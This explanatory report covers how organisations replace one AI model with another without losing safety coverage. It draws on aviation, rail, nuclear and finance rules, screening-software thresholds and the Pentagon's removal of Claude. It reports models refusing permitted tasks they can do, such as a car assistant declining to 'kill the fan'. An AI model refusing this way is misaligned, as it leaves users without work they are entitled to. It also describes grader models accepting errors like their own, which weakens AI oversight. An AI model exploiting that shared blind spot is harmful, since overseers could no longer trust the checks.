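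European regulators asked for more evidence. Cirrus flew more than 60 spins, and the plane recovered within one turn every time, losing 1,200 to 1,800 feet, whereas the parachute needs less than 1,000. But Cirrus warned that such a limited programme could not rule out unrecoverable spins. It also decided to remove the recovery instructions from the flight manual, because a pilot had to push the nose hard down when it might already seem to be pointing at the ground, and Cirrus thought few surprised pilots would do it. The Europeans drafted their own conditions, the FAA and Cirrus objected, and the matter was still unresolved in March 2004.

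A compensating feature also doesn't automatically earn credit in the next design. When Cirrus later built a jet with a parachute, the FAA treated the parachute as a supplement and didn't count it towards any of the requirements, according to AOPA's *FAA flight testing not required for Cirrus jet's parachute system*.

### Rail

French law requires every new metro or tram system, and every modified part of an existing one, to be *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME: at least as safe overall as what exists already. The state's technical service for these systems explains the principle in STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). "Overall" suggests that any gain can pay for any loss, but STRMTG sets limits:

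- A project can't count the road deaths it prevents by getting people out of their cars. STRMTG argues that this would drag down the safety of future rail systems.
- A gain on "individual" risks, such as hitting a pedestrian, can't make up for a shortfall on "collective" risks, such as derailments, collisions and fires. STRMTG's reasons are the severity of collective accidents and the public's strong aversion to them.
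- A weakness in one piece of equipment can and must be made good, either by another piece of equipment or by a rule for operating or maintaining the system.

A project can show that it meets the principle by following recognised standards, comparing the new system with an existing one, or doing a full risk analysis. For a comparison, the reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must also do a comparable job under comparable conditions, so a tram can't normally serve as the reference for a metro. The engineers have to list every difference between the two systems and deal with each one.

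They also have to account for any improvement in standards since the reference system was built. A new system can't enter service just by matching an unsatisfactory one. This works against the drift that drug researchers call biocreep, because the required standard rises with engineering practice even if the last system installed was poor.

The European Union (2013) has a similar method for changes to its main railways. A reference system must meet four conditions:

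1. It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today, in the country where the change will happen.
2. It has similar functions and connections to other systems.
3. It operates under similar conditions.
4. Its physical environment is similar.

If all four hold, the risks that the reference system covers count as acceptable, and the engineers need to look for hazards only where the new system deviates from it. Where it deviates, they must show that the new system is at least as safe, or add safety measures. The company proposing the change has to make the case. An independent body assesses that case but can't dictate whether the company uses standards, a reference system or a risk estimate.

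The first condition would matter a great deal for AI. An X-ray program that its vendor withdrew for commercial reasons might still be a fair reference, but if a regulator had banned it as unsafe, its replacement would need some other justification. The shortcut of examining only the deviations is harder to apply to AI, because nobody can list the differences between two neural networks.

France already applies the GAME principle to automated road vehicles that carry passengers (STRMTG, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent*, 2025). For innovative systems without a full set of standards or an acceptable reference, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* provides for a detailed risk analysis instead.

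### Nuclear power

The owner of an American nuclear plant who needs a spare part first asks whether the new part is identical to the old one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a part as a like-for-like replacement if, for instance, the owner has verified that the manufacturer has not changed the design, materials or production process. If something has changed, engineers carry out an equivalency evaluation. They write down the part's safety function and the characteristics that function depends on, such as strength or response time, then judge whether any difference could stop the part from working in the conditions the plant must withstand.

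Few users of a hosted AI model could pass even the first step, because even when the model's name stays the same, they usually can't verify that nothing behind it has changed.

For changes to the plant itself, the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether the owner needs permission in advance. As the NRC rewrote it in 1999, the owner has to answer eight questions. Four concern more than a minimal increase: in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already analyses, in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or in the consequences of either. The others are whether the change could create a new type of accident, whether it could create a malfunction with a different result, whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and whether it departs from the approved methods of calculation. (A presidential order of May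 2025 told the NRC to overhaul its reactor rules by November 2026, so anyone relying on the rule should check its current wording.)

If the answer to any of the eight questions is "yes", the owner needs the NRC's approval, however much safer the change makes the plant in other respects. The NRC may approve the change after weighing its gains and losses together, but the owner can't make that tradeoff on its own.

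Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed defines a "minimal" increase in radiation dose as at most a tenth of the gap between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units and the calculated dose is 60. The first change may add 4 units, a tenth of the gap of 40, and the next may add 3.6. After five such changes, the dose is about 76. The dose approaches the limit in ever smaller steps but can't cross it, whereas a fixed allowance of 4 units would take it to the limit after ten changes.

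The replacement of the steam generators at San Onofre in California shows what these questions can miss. Between 2009 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new generators from Mitsubishi. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the tubes were made of a more corrosion-resistant alloy. Edison sought approval for some related licence changes but concluded under 50.59 that the new design itself did not need approval. In January 2012, less than a year after one of the reactors had restarted, a tube leaked. Steam flow had made neighbouring tubes vibrate and wear against each other, and Mitsubishi's computer model had given too low a speed for the steam. Edison closed both reactors for good in 2013.

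The replacement was better protected against corrosion, a known hazard, but failed because of a different one. The list included a question about new kinds of malfunction, but such a question helps only if someone thinks of the right answer.

Digital replacements made it much harder to judge whether a new part in a nuclear plant could cause a malfunction with a different result from those covered in the plant's safety report. A reactor may have four separate analogue channels that can each detect a dangerous pressure, so that if one drifts, the others still work. If four copies of the same software replace them, each channel may be more accurate than before, but one programming error could disable all four at once. If the safety report assumed that only one channel fails at a time, losing all four is a malfunction with a different result.

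The NRC's policy since 1993 has been to ask for a different means of protection where such a shared fault could disable a safety function. In 2018 it clarified that for less critical equipment, owners could argue from the quality and simplicity of the design that a shared fault was sufficiently unlikely. It did not extend this to the wholesale replacement of the systems that shut a reactor down. (AI safeguards built on one model can share errors in the same way, which the next section takes up.)

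### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that depend on technology suppliers. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also have an exit plan that identifies alternatives and how to move to them. The firm must test this plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Leaving the supplier must not disrupt the business, put the firm in breach of its legal duties, or harm the continuity and quality of its service to clients.

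Firms record their assessments in a register, rating such suppliers on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". They give a reason for either of the two hardest ratings, such as a lack of real alternatives or the difficulty of moving data. European supervisors also use substitutability as one criterion for deciding which suppliers to oversee directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

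These ratings measure how hard it is to leave a supplier. A bank could rate its fraud-detection supplier "easily substitutable" because three competitors offer the same service and can connect within a week. That rating does not show whether a competitor's model would catch the same frauds as the present one. The duty to protect the quality of service comes closer to addressing coverage, but the bank still decides how to measure quality.

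American bank supervisors used to recommend a more direct comparison. Their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, described "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares the forecasts of the original model and an adjusted version with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did not outperform the original, the bank was to expect that it would need more work before replacing the original. This is stricter than a non-inferiority test, since equal performance isn't enough. But it compares overall performance, so it can still miss cases that the original handled correctly and the adjusted version does not.

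The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, together with matching documents from two other agencies. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists parallel outcomes analysis among the detailed discussions that the agencies dropped. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for those.

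The agencies say banks should generally validate a model before its first use, but accept that an urgent business need may not leave time for it. In that case, a bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Having to replace a model because its supplier is retiring it at short notice would probably count as an urgent need.

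### May gains on some hazards pay for losses on others?

Suppose a new tram design would prevent five pedestrian deaths over its lifetime and cause one additional death in derailments. (The numbers are invented.) Under the French guide, the gain can't offset the loss. Someone who cares only about the total would object that refusing the design would result in four more deaths overall, and that a death under a tram is as bad as a death inside one. The FAA reasoned partly in this way about the SR20. The agency's spin requirement had been in place for decades, the fatal accident rate had barely changed in 15 years, and most of the deaths happened at heights where the requirement could not help.

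But in the FAA's trade, unlike many others, the same pilots who give up some protection at high altitude get more of it near the ground, and every flight includes a take-off and a landing. If the FAA's estimates were right, each pilot's own risk went down. At the fictional hospital, the new X-ray software finds eight more collapsed lungs in the X-ray room but eight fewer at the bedside, so the bedside patients lose protection and get nothing in return.

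A trade that lowers everyone's expected risk may still be fair to healthy people who don't know which group they will end up in. This argument works for X-ray machines, since anybody might one day be in either group. It fails when people know their group beforehand. If a program for diagnosing skin cancer gets better on light skin and worse on dark skin, people with dark skin can't expect to share in the gain.

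US rules for rocket launches set two limits on risk to the public. One caps expected casualties among the public as a whole at 1 per 10,000 launches, and the other caps the risk to any individual at one in a million per launch. A low total therefore can't justify a high risk to the people living nearest the launch site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) lets applicants replace many other launch requirements if they "clearly and convincingly" show that the alternative is equally safe, but it doesn't let them replace these two limits.

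A second objection to trading is that people have organised their work around what the old system does well, as did the doctor who stopped checking predictions for elderly patients. Some SR20 pilots had learned in other planes to fly out of a spin, and that habit could keep them from using the parachute.

A strict rule can, however, keep a worse system in use. Before 1999, the wording of 50.59 required NRC approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Read literally, that covered increases too small to matter, so the NRC added the word "minimal". Plant owners have also long complained that uncertainty about approval for digital equipment made them keep ageing analogue parts.

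A no-loss rule also favours whichever system came first. The hospital's two X-ray programs each catch 15 collapsed lungs that the other misses, so the rule would forbid replacing either one with the other. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old program, a hospital that refuses the new one would lose all 80 detections instead of 15.

These regulators often avoid weighing gains against losses by requiring that the loss be repaired. The FAA demanded better behaviour in a stall because it doubted that the parachute alone was enough at high altitudes. The EU's rail method calls for extra measures wherever a new system falls short of its reference, and in France a tram design with a higher risk of derailment needs some other protection against it. The hospital could likewise have a second radiologist read the bedside images and keep the gains in the X-ray room. Gains then need to be weighed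 only against losses that nobody can repair at an acceptable cost. In those cases, the argument for accepting the new system is much stronger if the people who bear the loss also share in the gain.

| Sector and rule | What is compared | Who must prove it | Can gains offset losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: equivalent level of safety | The design with the protection that a requirement was meant to give | The applicant | Yes, through compensating features that serve the same purpose |
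| Rail, France: GAME | The new system with current standards, a proven system or a safety target | The project's promoters | Partly; gains on individual risks can't offset collective ones |
| Rail, EU: reference system | The new system with a similar one that would still get approval | The company proposing the change; an independent body assesses the case | Not by default; an explicit risk estimate may combine hazards if the criteria allow |
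| Nuclear, US: equivalency evaluation | The new part with the old part's safety function | The plant owner | No; the part must still do its safety job |
| Nuclear, US: 10 CFR 50.59 | The changed plant with its safety report | The plant owner | Not without the NRC's approval |
| Finance, EU: DORA | The present supplier with the available alternatives | The financial firm | Not addressed; no count by hazard |
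| Finance, US: 2011 guidance, now withdrawn | Forecasts of the original and adjusted models with real outcomes | The bank | Yes, in effect, because overall performance decides |
| Finance, US: 2026 guidance | A model's outputs with real outcomes | The bank, but the guidance is not enforceable | Not addressed |

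## What else in the workflow changes when the model is swapped?

A model's output reaches people through a workflow that includes a threshold, a prompt, other programs, further safeguards and the staff who act on the result. Organisations have usually fitted all of these to the old model. If they replace only the model, they can miss cases that the new one is able to handle.

### The same cut-off on a different scale

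CAD4TB, a program from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. Screening programmes choose a threshold and ask everyone who scores above it for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compares versions 5, 6 and 7 on the X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had tuberculosis confirmed by sputum tests. The three versions were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but their median scores were 28, 35 and 11 respectively.

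| Version | Threshold | Cases missed, of 99 | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 40 | 11 | 45.9% |
| 7 | 40 | 33 | 10.3% |
| 6, recalibrated | 47 | 17 | 23.7% |
| 7, recalibrated | 20 | 20 | 33.5% |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many cases. Its laboratory workload would also have fallen by more than three quarters, and staff might well have taken that for an improvement.

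The recalibrated thresholds are the ones at which each version came closest to a radiologist's sensitivity of 81%. Recalibration fixed the missed cases but didn't make the two versions equal. Version 7 still found three fewer cases than version 6, and it sent about 970 more people for a test. (The comparison probably flatters version 5 a little, because people without symptoms gave sputum only if version 5 had scored them above 25.)

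Scores can also shift upward. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a Korean competitor on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version found 253 cases and raised 1,315 false alarms, while the new version found 270 and raised 1,868. The change would not have directly harmed anyone with tuberculosis, but a laboratory with a fixed budget would have run out of tests sooner.

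Raising the new version's threshold to 0.480 brought it back to 253 detected cases, with 1,380 false alarms. Its AUC was significantly higher than the old version's (0.78 against 0.76), but the improvement came at thresholds that miss more than a quarter of cases, and screening programmes don't normally use such thresholds. The 253 cases each version detected may not be the same people. By the formula for two overall scores, the new version could miss up to 27 of the cases the old version detected.

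### What recalibration needs

The quick way to recalibrate is to run the new system on recent cases and pick the threshold that flags the same share of them as before, which requires no diagnoses. This keeps the workload constant but not the detection rate. In South Africa, version 7 had to flag 33.5% of people to find as many cases as version 5 found by flagging 27.0%. Set to flag 27.0%, version 7 would probably have found fewer.

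Matching the two models' sensitivity takes many confirmed cases. Even with 99 confirmed cases, the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 80% ran from about 70% to 87%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side takes about 250. If 1% of the population has tuberculosis, a programme has to screen about 25,000 people to find that many.

Codlin and colleagues describe two ways that tuberculosis programmes choose a threshold. The first, recommended by a World Health Organization unit, is to screen without the software until there is enough data to choose one. The second is to start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as test results come in, so the first people screened get the worst setting. Both methods are burdensome, and a programme may have to repeat the process for every new version. The Stop TB Partnership, an international health body, also lists "set and forget" as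 a strategy, but warns that no one threshold gives the same results across products or versions.

In Britain, the developer of a mammography program used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose that centre's threshold, and said it would do the same before any clinical use, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, setting a separate threshold for each make of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

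A large archive can still be out of date. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of Google's mammography program on images from 2016. In 2023 they ran it at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks they made the program less sensitive, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

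The program still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so most of the problem was the threshold. Newer equipment may be part of the cause. In the older archive, the program recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from its predecessor. But the researchers chose the new thresholds mainly based on recall rates. The whole trial contained only 73 cancers found at screening, far too few to measure how much the adjustment reduced detection.

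A threshold also determines how much work reaches the next step. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million examinations. Replacing one of two human readers with AI left the number of detected cancers about the same on average. But the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two human readers do. Each disagreement goes to arbitration, usually by another radiologist. Arbitrations rose by 270% in one study and by 305% in another, where a stricter threshold reduced the rise to 113%. A panel with four times its usual caseload may decide less carefully, and simulations that reuse old decisions can't measure that effect.

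### Prompts

Users can adjust a language model through its prompt, the instructions that accompany each case, but not through a simple threshold. Engineers often refine a prompt for months based on one model's mistakes. Their additions include guidance that is good for any model and corrections that only compensate for that model's tendencies.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers automatically tuned prompts for individual models on chess puzzles, then gave the prompts to other models. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised the second model's score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

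In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the plain prompt the researchers started from. A model's size does not predict whether its prompts will transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts that researchers had shortened as far as they could for each model. Those from a small Gemma model worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while those from a Qwen model eight times its size transferred less well.

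Averages conceal lost cases here as well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for one model changed another model's accuracy by an average of −1.4 percentage points on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. But it changed 9.6% of the individual answers. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 5.5% were lost and 4.1% gained. (Some probably went from one wrong answer to another, so the true loss is likely to be smaller.)

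An organisation therefore has to decide which prompt to use in the paired comparison. Running the new model on the old prompt shows what happens if someone changes only the model's name in a settings file. Rewriting the prompt first gives the new model a fairer chance, but the engineers then need fresh cases for the comparison, because they have fitted the prompt to the cases they used while rewriting it.

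### Formats, refusals and tool calls

In most automated workflows, another program reads the model's answer. A model can identify a hazard correctly and still fail because it wraps the answer in formatting that the program can't parse. Xu and Wu found this pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Verint dropped two candidates for Claude 3 Haiku's role for a similar reason. If the program passes an unreadable answer to a person, the organisation only loses some time, but if it records "no finding", the case is lost without anyone being told.

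Swapping models can also lose cases because the new model refuses requests that the old one answered. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but they differ on which requests to decline. A model may refuse a task it is able to do, as the car assistant did when asked to "kill the fan". The problem is more serious at a poison control centre, where nearly every question is about a lethal dose. A test set of politely worded questions would not reveal these refusals.

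A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software, for instance to look up a patient's potassium level. A new model may attempt the right lookup but request a field that the hospital's database doesn't have, or write the date in the wrong order. It may also answer without looking anything up. Graders who see only a fluent final answer can easily miss these failures.

Small failure rates at each step add up. Here is an invented comparison, which assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated:

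| Step | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the hazard | 92% | 95% |
| Doesn't refuse | 99.5% | 99% |
| Makes the right tool call | 99.5% | 97% |
| Answers in a readable format | 99.5% | 98% |
| All four | 90.6% | 89.4% |

The new model is better at the hard part of the task but covers fewer hazards. Engineers can recover most of the lost coverage with little work, by making the parser more tolerant or describing the tools more clearly, if they test the whole workflow and record the step at which each case failed.

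### One checklist, six models

Two models can also detect different things when they follow the same prompt and format. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models analyse AI policies by scoring each of 31 checklist items from 0 to 100. The items were grouped under five goals, including national security, safety and civil rights.

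The clearest example comes from *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), by the same researchers. It concerns a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI. When asked only what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok agreed that it was about national security. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control document and overlooked the safety provisions. An agency that had used Claude to find such provisions and then switched to Grok would have missed them in this rule, and the simple question would not have revealed the loss.

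The pattern appeared in other documents. GPT-5.2 scored the AI provisions of a US defence act at 46 for safety and security, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them at 43.75. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same provisions 38.75 for national security and zero for both antitrust and civil rights. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 each gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and almost zero for industrial policy.

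A model that gives a low score may have found the provision and judged it minor rather than overlooked it. The researchers' reference scores can't show which happened, because they come from a program that measures how closely a text resembles each checklist item and can't tell a provision that requires audits from one that exempts companies from them. The researchers also can't say how much of the difference is variation between runs, and they didn't test other prompts. Their paper groups Kimi K2.5 with the broad scorers, but their article groups it with Grok. An agency that cares about audit provisions would learn more by asking each model to quote every one it finds and having a lawyer check the list.

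### Safeguards that stay in place

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs every prescription past two AI checks, and either can stop it. Among 100 dangerous prescriptions, the first check misses 10. The pharmacy replaces the second check with one that catches far more:

| | Caught, of the 90 that the first check catches | Caught, of the 10 that the first check misses | Caught in total | Missed by both checks |
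|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old second check** | 62 | 8 | 70 | 2 |
| **New second check** | 82 | 3 | 85 | 7 |

The new check catches 15 more dangerous prescriptions than the old one, but the number that reach patients rises from 2 to 7. Its 20 extra catches in the first column don't reduce that number, because the first check stops those prescriptions anyway. Of the 10 that the first check misses, the new check catches 3, while the old one caught 8. If the new check's misses had been unrelated to the first check's, it would have caught 8 or 9 of them.

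The pharmacy could easily fail to notice this in testing. Only the 10 cases out of 100 that the first check misses matter, and even the most lopsided possible split among them, five lost and none gained, isn't significant on McNemar's test. The pharmacy would need about 1,000 dangerous prescriptions to get 100 that the first check misses. Using a file of the first check's known misses, collected over the years, would take much less work.

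Replacing the first check can also reduce coverage, because the second check may have been useful mainly for catching the particular mistakes the old one made.

### How alike language models' errors are

Evidence that separately written programs share errors dates back to Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Language models have more in common than those programs did because their developers train them on much of the same text.

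Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

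These figures describe which wrong answer two models give once both are wrong. For a check that only stops or passes a prescription, the pharmacy needs to know how often both are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of that, called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

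Observed agreement is the share of cases that both systems get right or both get wrong, and expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. The pharmacy's first check and its old second check agree on 64 of the 100 prescriptions (both catch 62 and both miss 2). If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, so their error consistency is −0.06, slightly below chance. The first check and the new second check agree on 89%, compared with an expected 78%, so their error consistency is 0.50.

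Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice tests so that it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how confident the models are. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this increase, and its cause is still unresolved.

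The overlap also affects workflows in which one model grades another's answers. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, getting 51% right against 41%. A grader tends to accept errors it would have made itself. So if an organisation replaces the model that does the work with a relative of the model that checks it, the check may get weaker even though the checking model hasn't changed.

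Both papers rely on multiple-choice questions and old models, so their exact figures won't carry over to a current workflow. More accurate models also make fewer errors, which can outweigh the greater overlap. The pharmacy's result is not the usual outcome, but it is worth testing for.

Replacing a person with AI may reduce the overlap. Kelly and colleagues simulated a workflow in which Google's program replaced the second human reader. The human and the program together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found. That is a large net gain, but 35 of the 40 were high-risk tumours. The simulated workflow also needed 46% fewer readings before arbitration and 60% more arbitration readings.

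### People who knew the old system

The last safeguard is usually a person, who has learned from experience when to trust the old system. Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects that knowledge. They hired people online to play a game in which an AI classified objects on a production line as defective or not. For each object, a player could accept the AI's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or do the work without the AI and neither gain nor lose money.

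Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so players could learn only where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, and not how to spot defects themselves.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed only on a subset of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and those players earned more. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right. These teams did worse than teams whose Marvin never improved, because the players had to discover the new errors by losing money on them.

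A player who has learned to accept Marvin's answers on everything except blue squares, the 20% of objects that Marvin gets wrong, earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round. Suppose Marvin then masters blue squares but starts to fail on 15% of the objects, all of them ones that she trusts. If she keeps to her habit, her earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%.

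Players could recover because they learned after every round whether they had been right. A doctor may wait months to learn that a patient had cancer, or never find out. A radiologist, though, can look at the image and disagree with the software for good reasons, which Marvin's players couldn't do. The game shows that the effect is real, but its size in a hospital could be quite different.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how often ordinary retraining would cause the problem. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The added data improved the AUC every time, but the second model was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right, depending on the task and the type of model. Penalising new errors during training raised that share, at first with little loss of accuracy. A developer can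 do this for its own updates, but a rival vendor would need the customer to supply the old model's answers.

Later research has done more to improve such training than to observe people at work. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), for instance, fits the update to each user's experience of the old model. In medicine, *Is a score enough?* illustrates the practical difficulty with a hypothetical program that scores images from 0 to 5. After an update, an image that used to score 3 now scores 2, and the radiologist may not know that anything has changed.

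A nationwide German study cited by Sossavi and colleagues gives some evidence of how much radiologists adapt to such software. The median time to read a mammogram was 39 seconds with AI support and 67 seconds without. The readers with AI found 17.6% more cancers, so reading faster doesn't seem to have done harm. But readers who have learned to move quickly past the images that one program marks as normal may keep that pace with its replacement, which misses different cancers.

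## What happened when organisations were forced to replace a model?

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first large language model to run on the US military's classified networks. Staff used it mainly to sift and summarise intelligence, often through Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises satellite images, drone footage and other data. They also used it to identify potential military targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

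On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that one judge sided with Anthropic in August and an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September.

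CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days to remove the technology. They could get an exemption only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", and only with a plan for reducing the risk of keeping Claude. Any replacement had to pass security reviews, but CBS News mentions no requirement to check that it could do the same work.

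Most of what the public knows about the effects comes from people with a stake in the outcome. In March, Military Times carried a Reuters report based largely on anonymous staff and contractors who liked Claude. One official said staff were now searching some large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's programming tool. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Another expected recertifying the affected systems to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

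In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called installing a different model simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried more that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game likewise kept checking for the old mistakes when its AI, Marvin, began making new ones.

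Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was much more optimistic. In May he expected rival companies to match Anthropic's best models with new releases every month or two. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September he said the transition had "been great" and was about 90% complete. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had as much reason to call the change a success as Claude's fans had to call it a mistake. Users can also prefer a faster model that misses more, so their preference doesn't show that coverage was maintained.

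An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, which lacked agents and connections to other software. A better model behind the same portal might not have helped much.

That portal does give some idea of how long approval takes. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon be available there. A June report gave OpenAI's new date as early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but the product went live on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. ChatGPT didn't replace Claude there, because the dispute had kept Claude off GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini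 in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). For its classified networks, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven suppliers on 1 May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). If Michael's 90% is right, most of the move took a little over four months from then, well under Saunders's estimate.

The six months ran out in late August. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people had told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Some also described its use through Maven, although Michael had said that all the Maven work moved "months ago". They may have been describing earlier months, but no public record shows whether they were. The October statement may also have been too broad. When CNBC asked Michael in November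 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### The trial with 25 users

The Pentagon ran a side-by-side trial. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report citing one unnamed senior official, gives the fullest account. The trial began at the start of March with 25 "power users", people in five regional commands who already used the department's AI tools heavily. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven, to see which they preferred and which best supported military operations.

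The official said early results showed that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that adapting the prompts to each model improved its work. Both results fit the research on prompts and disagreement, but neither shows which answers were right. The official gave no metrics or rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation, which it doesn't appear to have done.

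The Bloomberg report doesn't say whether Claude was one of the models in the trial. If it wasn't, the trial could rank the candidates but couldn't show what the Pentagon would lose by dropping Claude. Nobody seems to have published a paired comparison of Claude and its replacements on military work, though a classified one may exist. The Pentagon could have made one, because Claude kept running for seven months after the order. Analysts could have given Claude and a replacement the same old intelligence reports and examined the cases where their answers differed.

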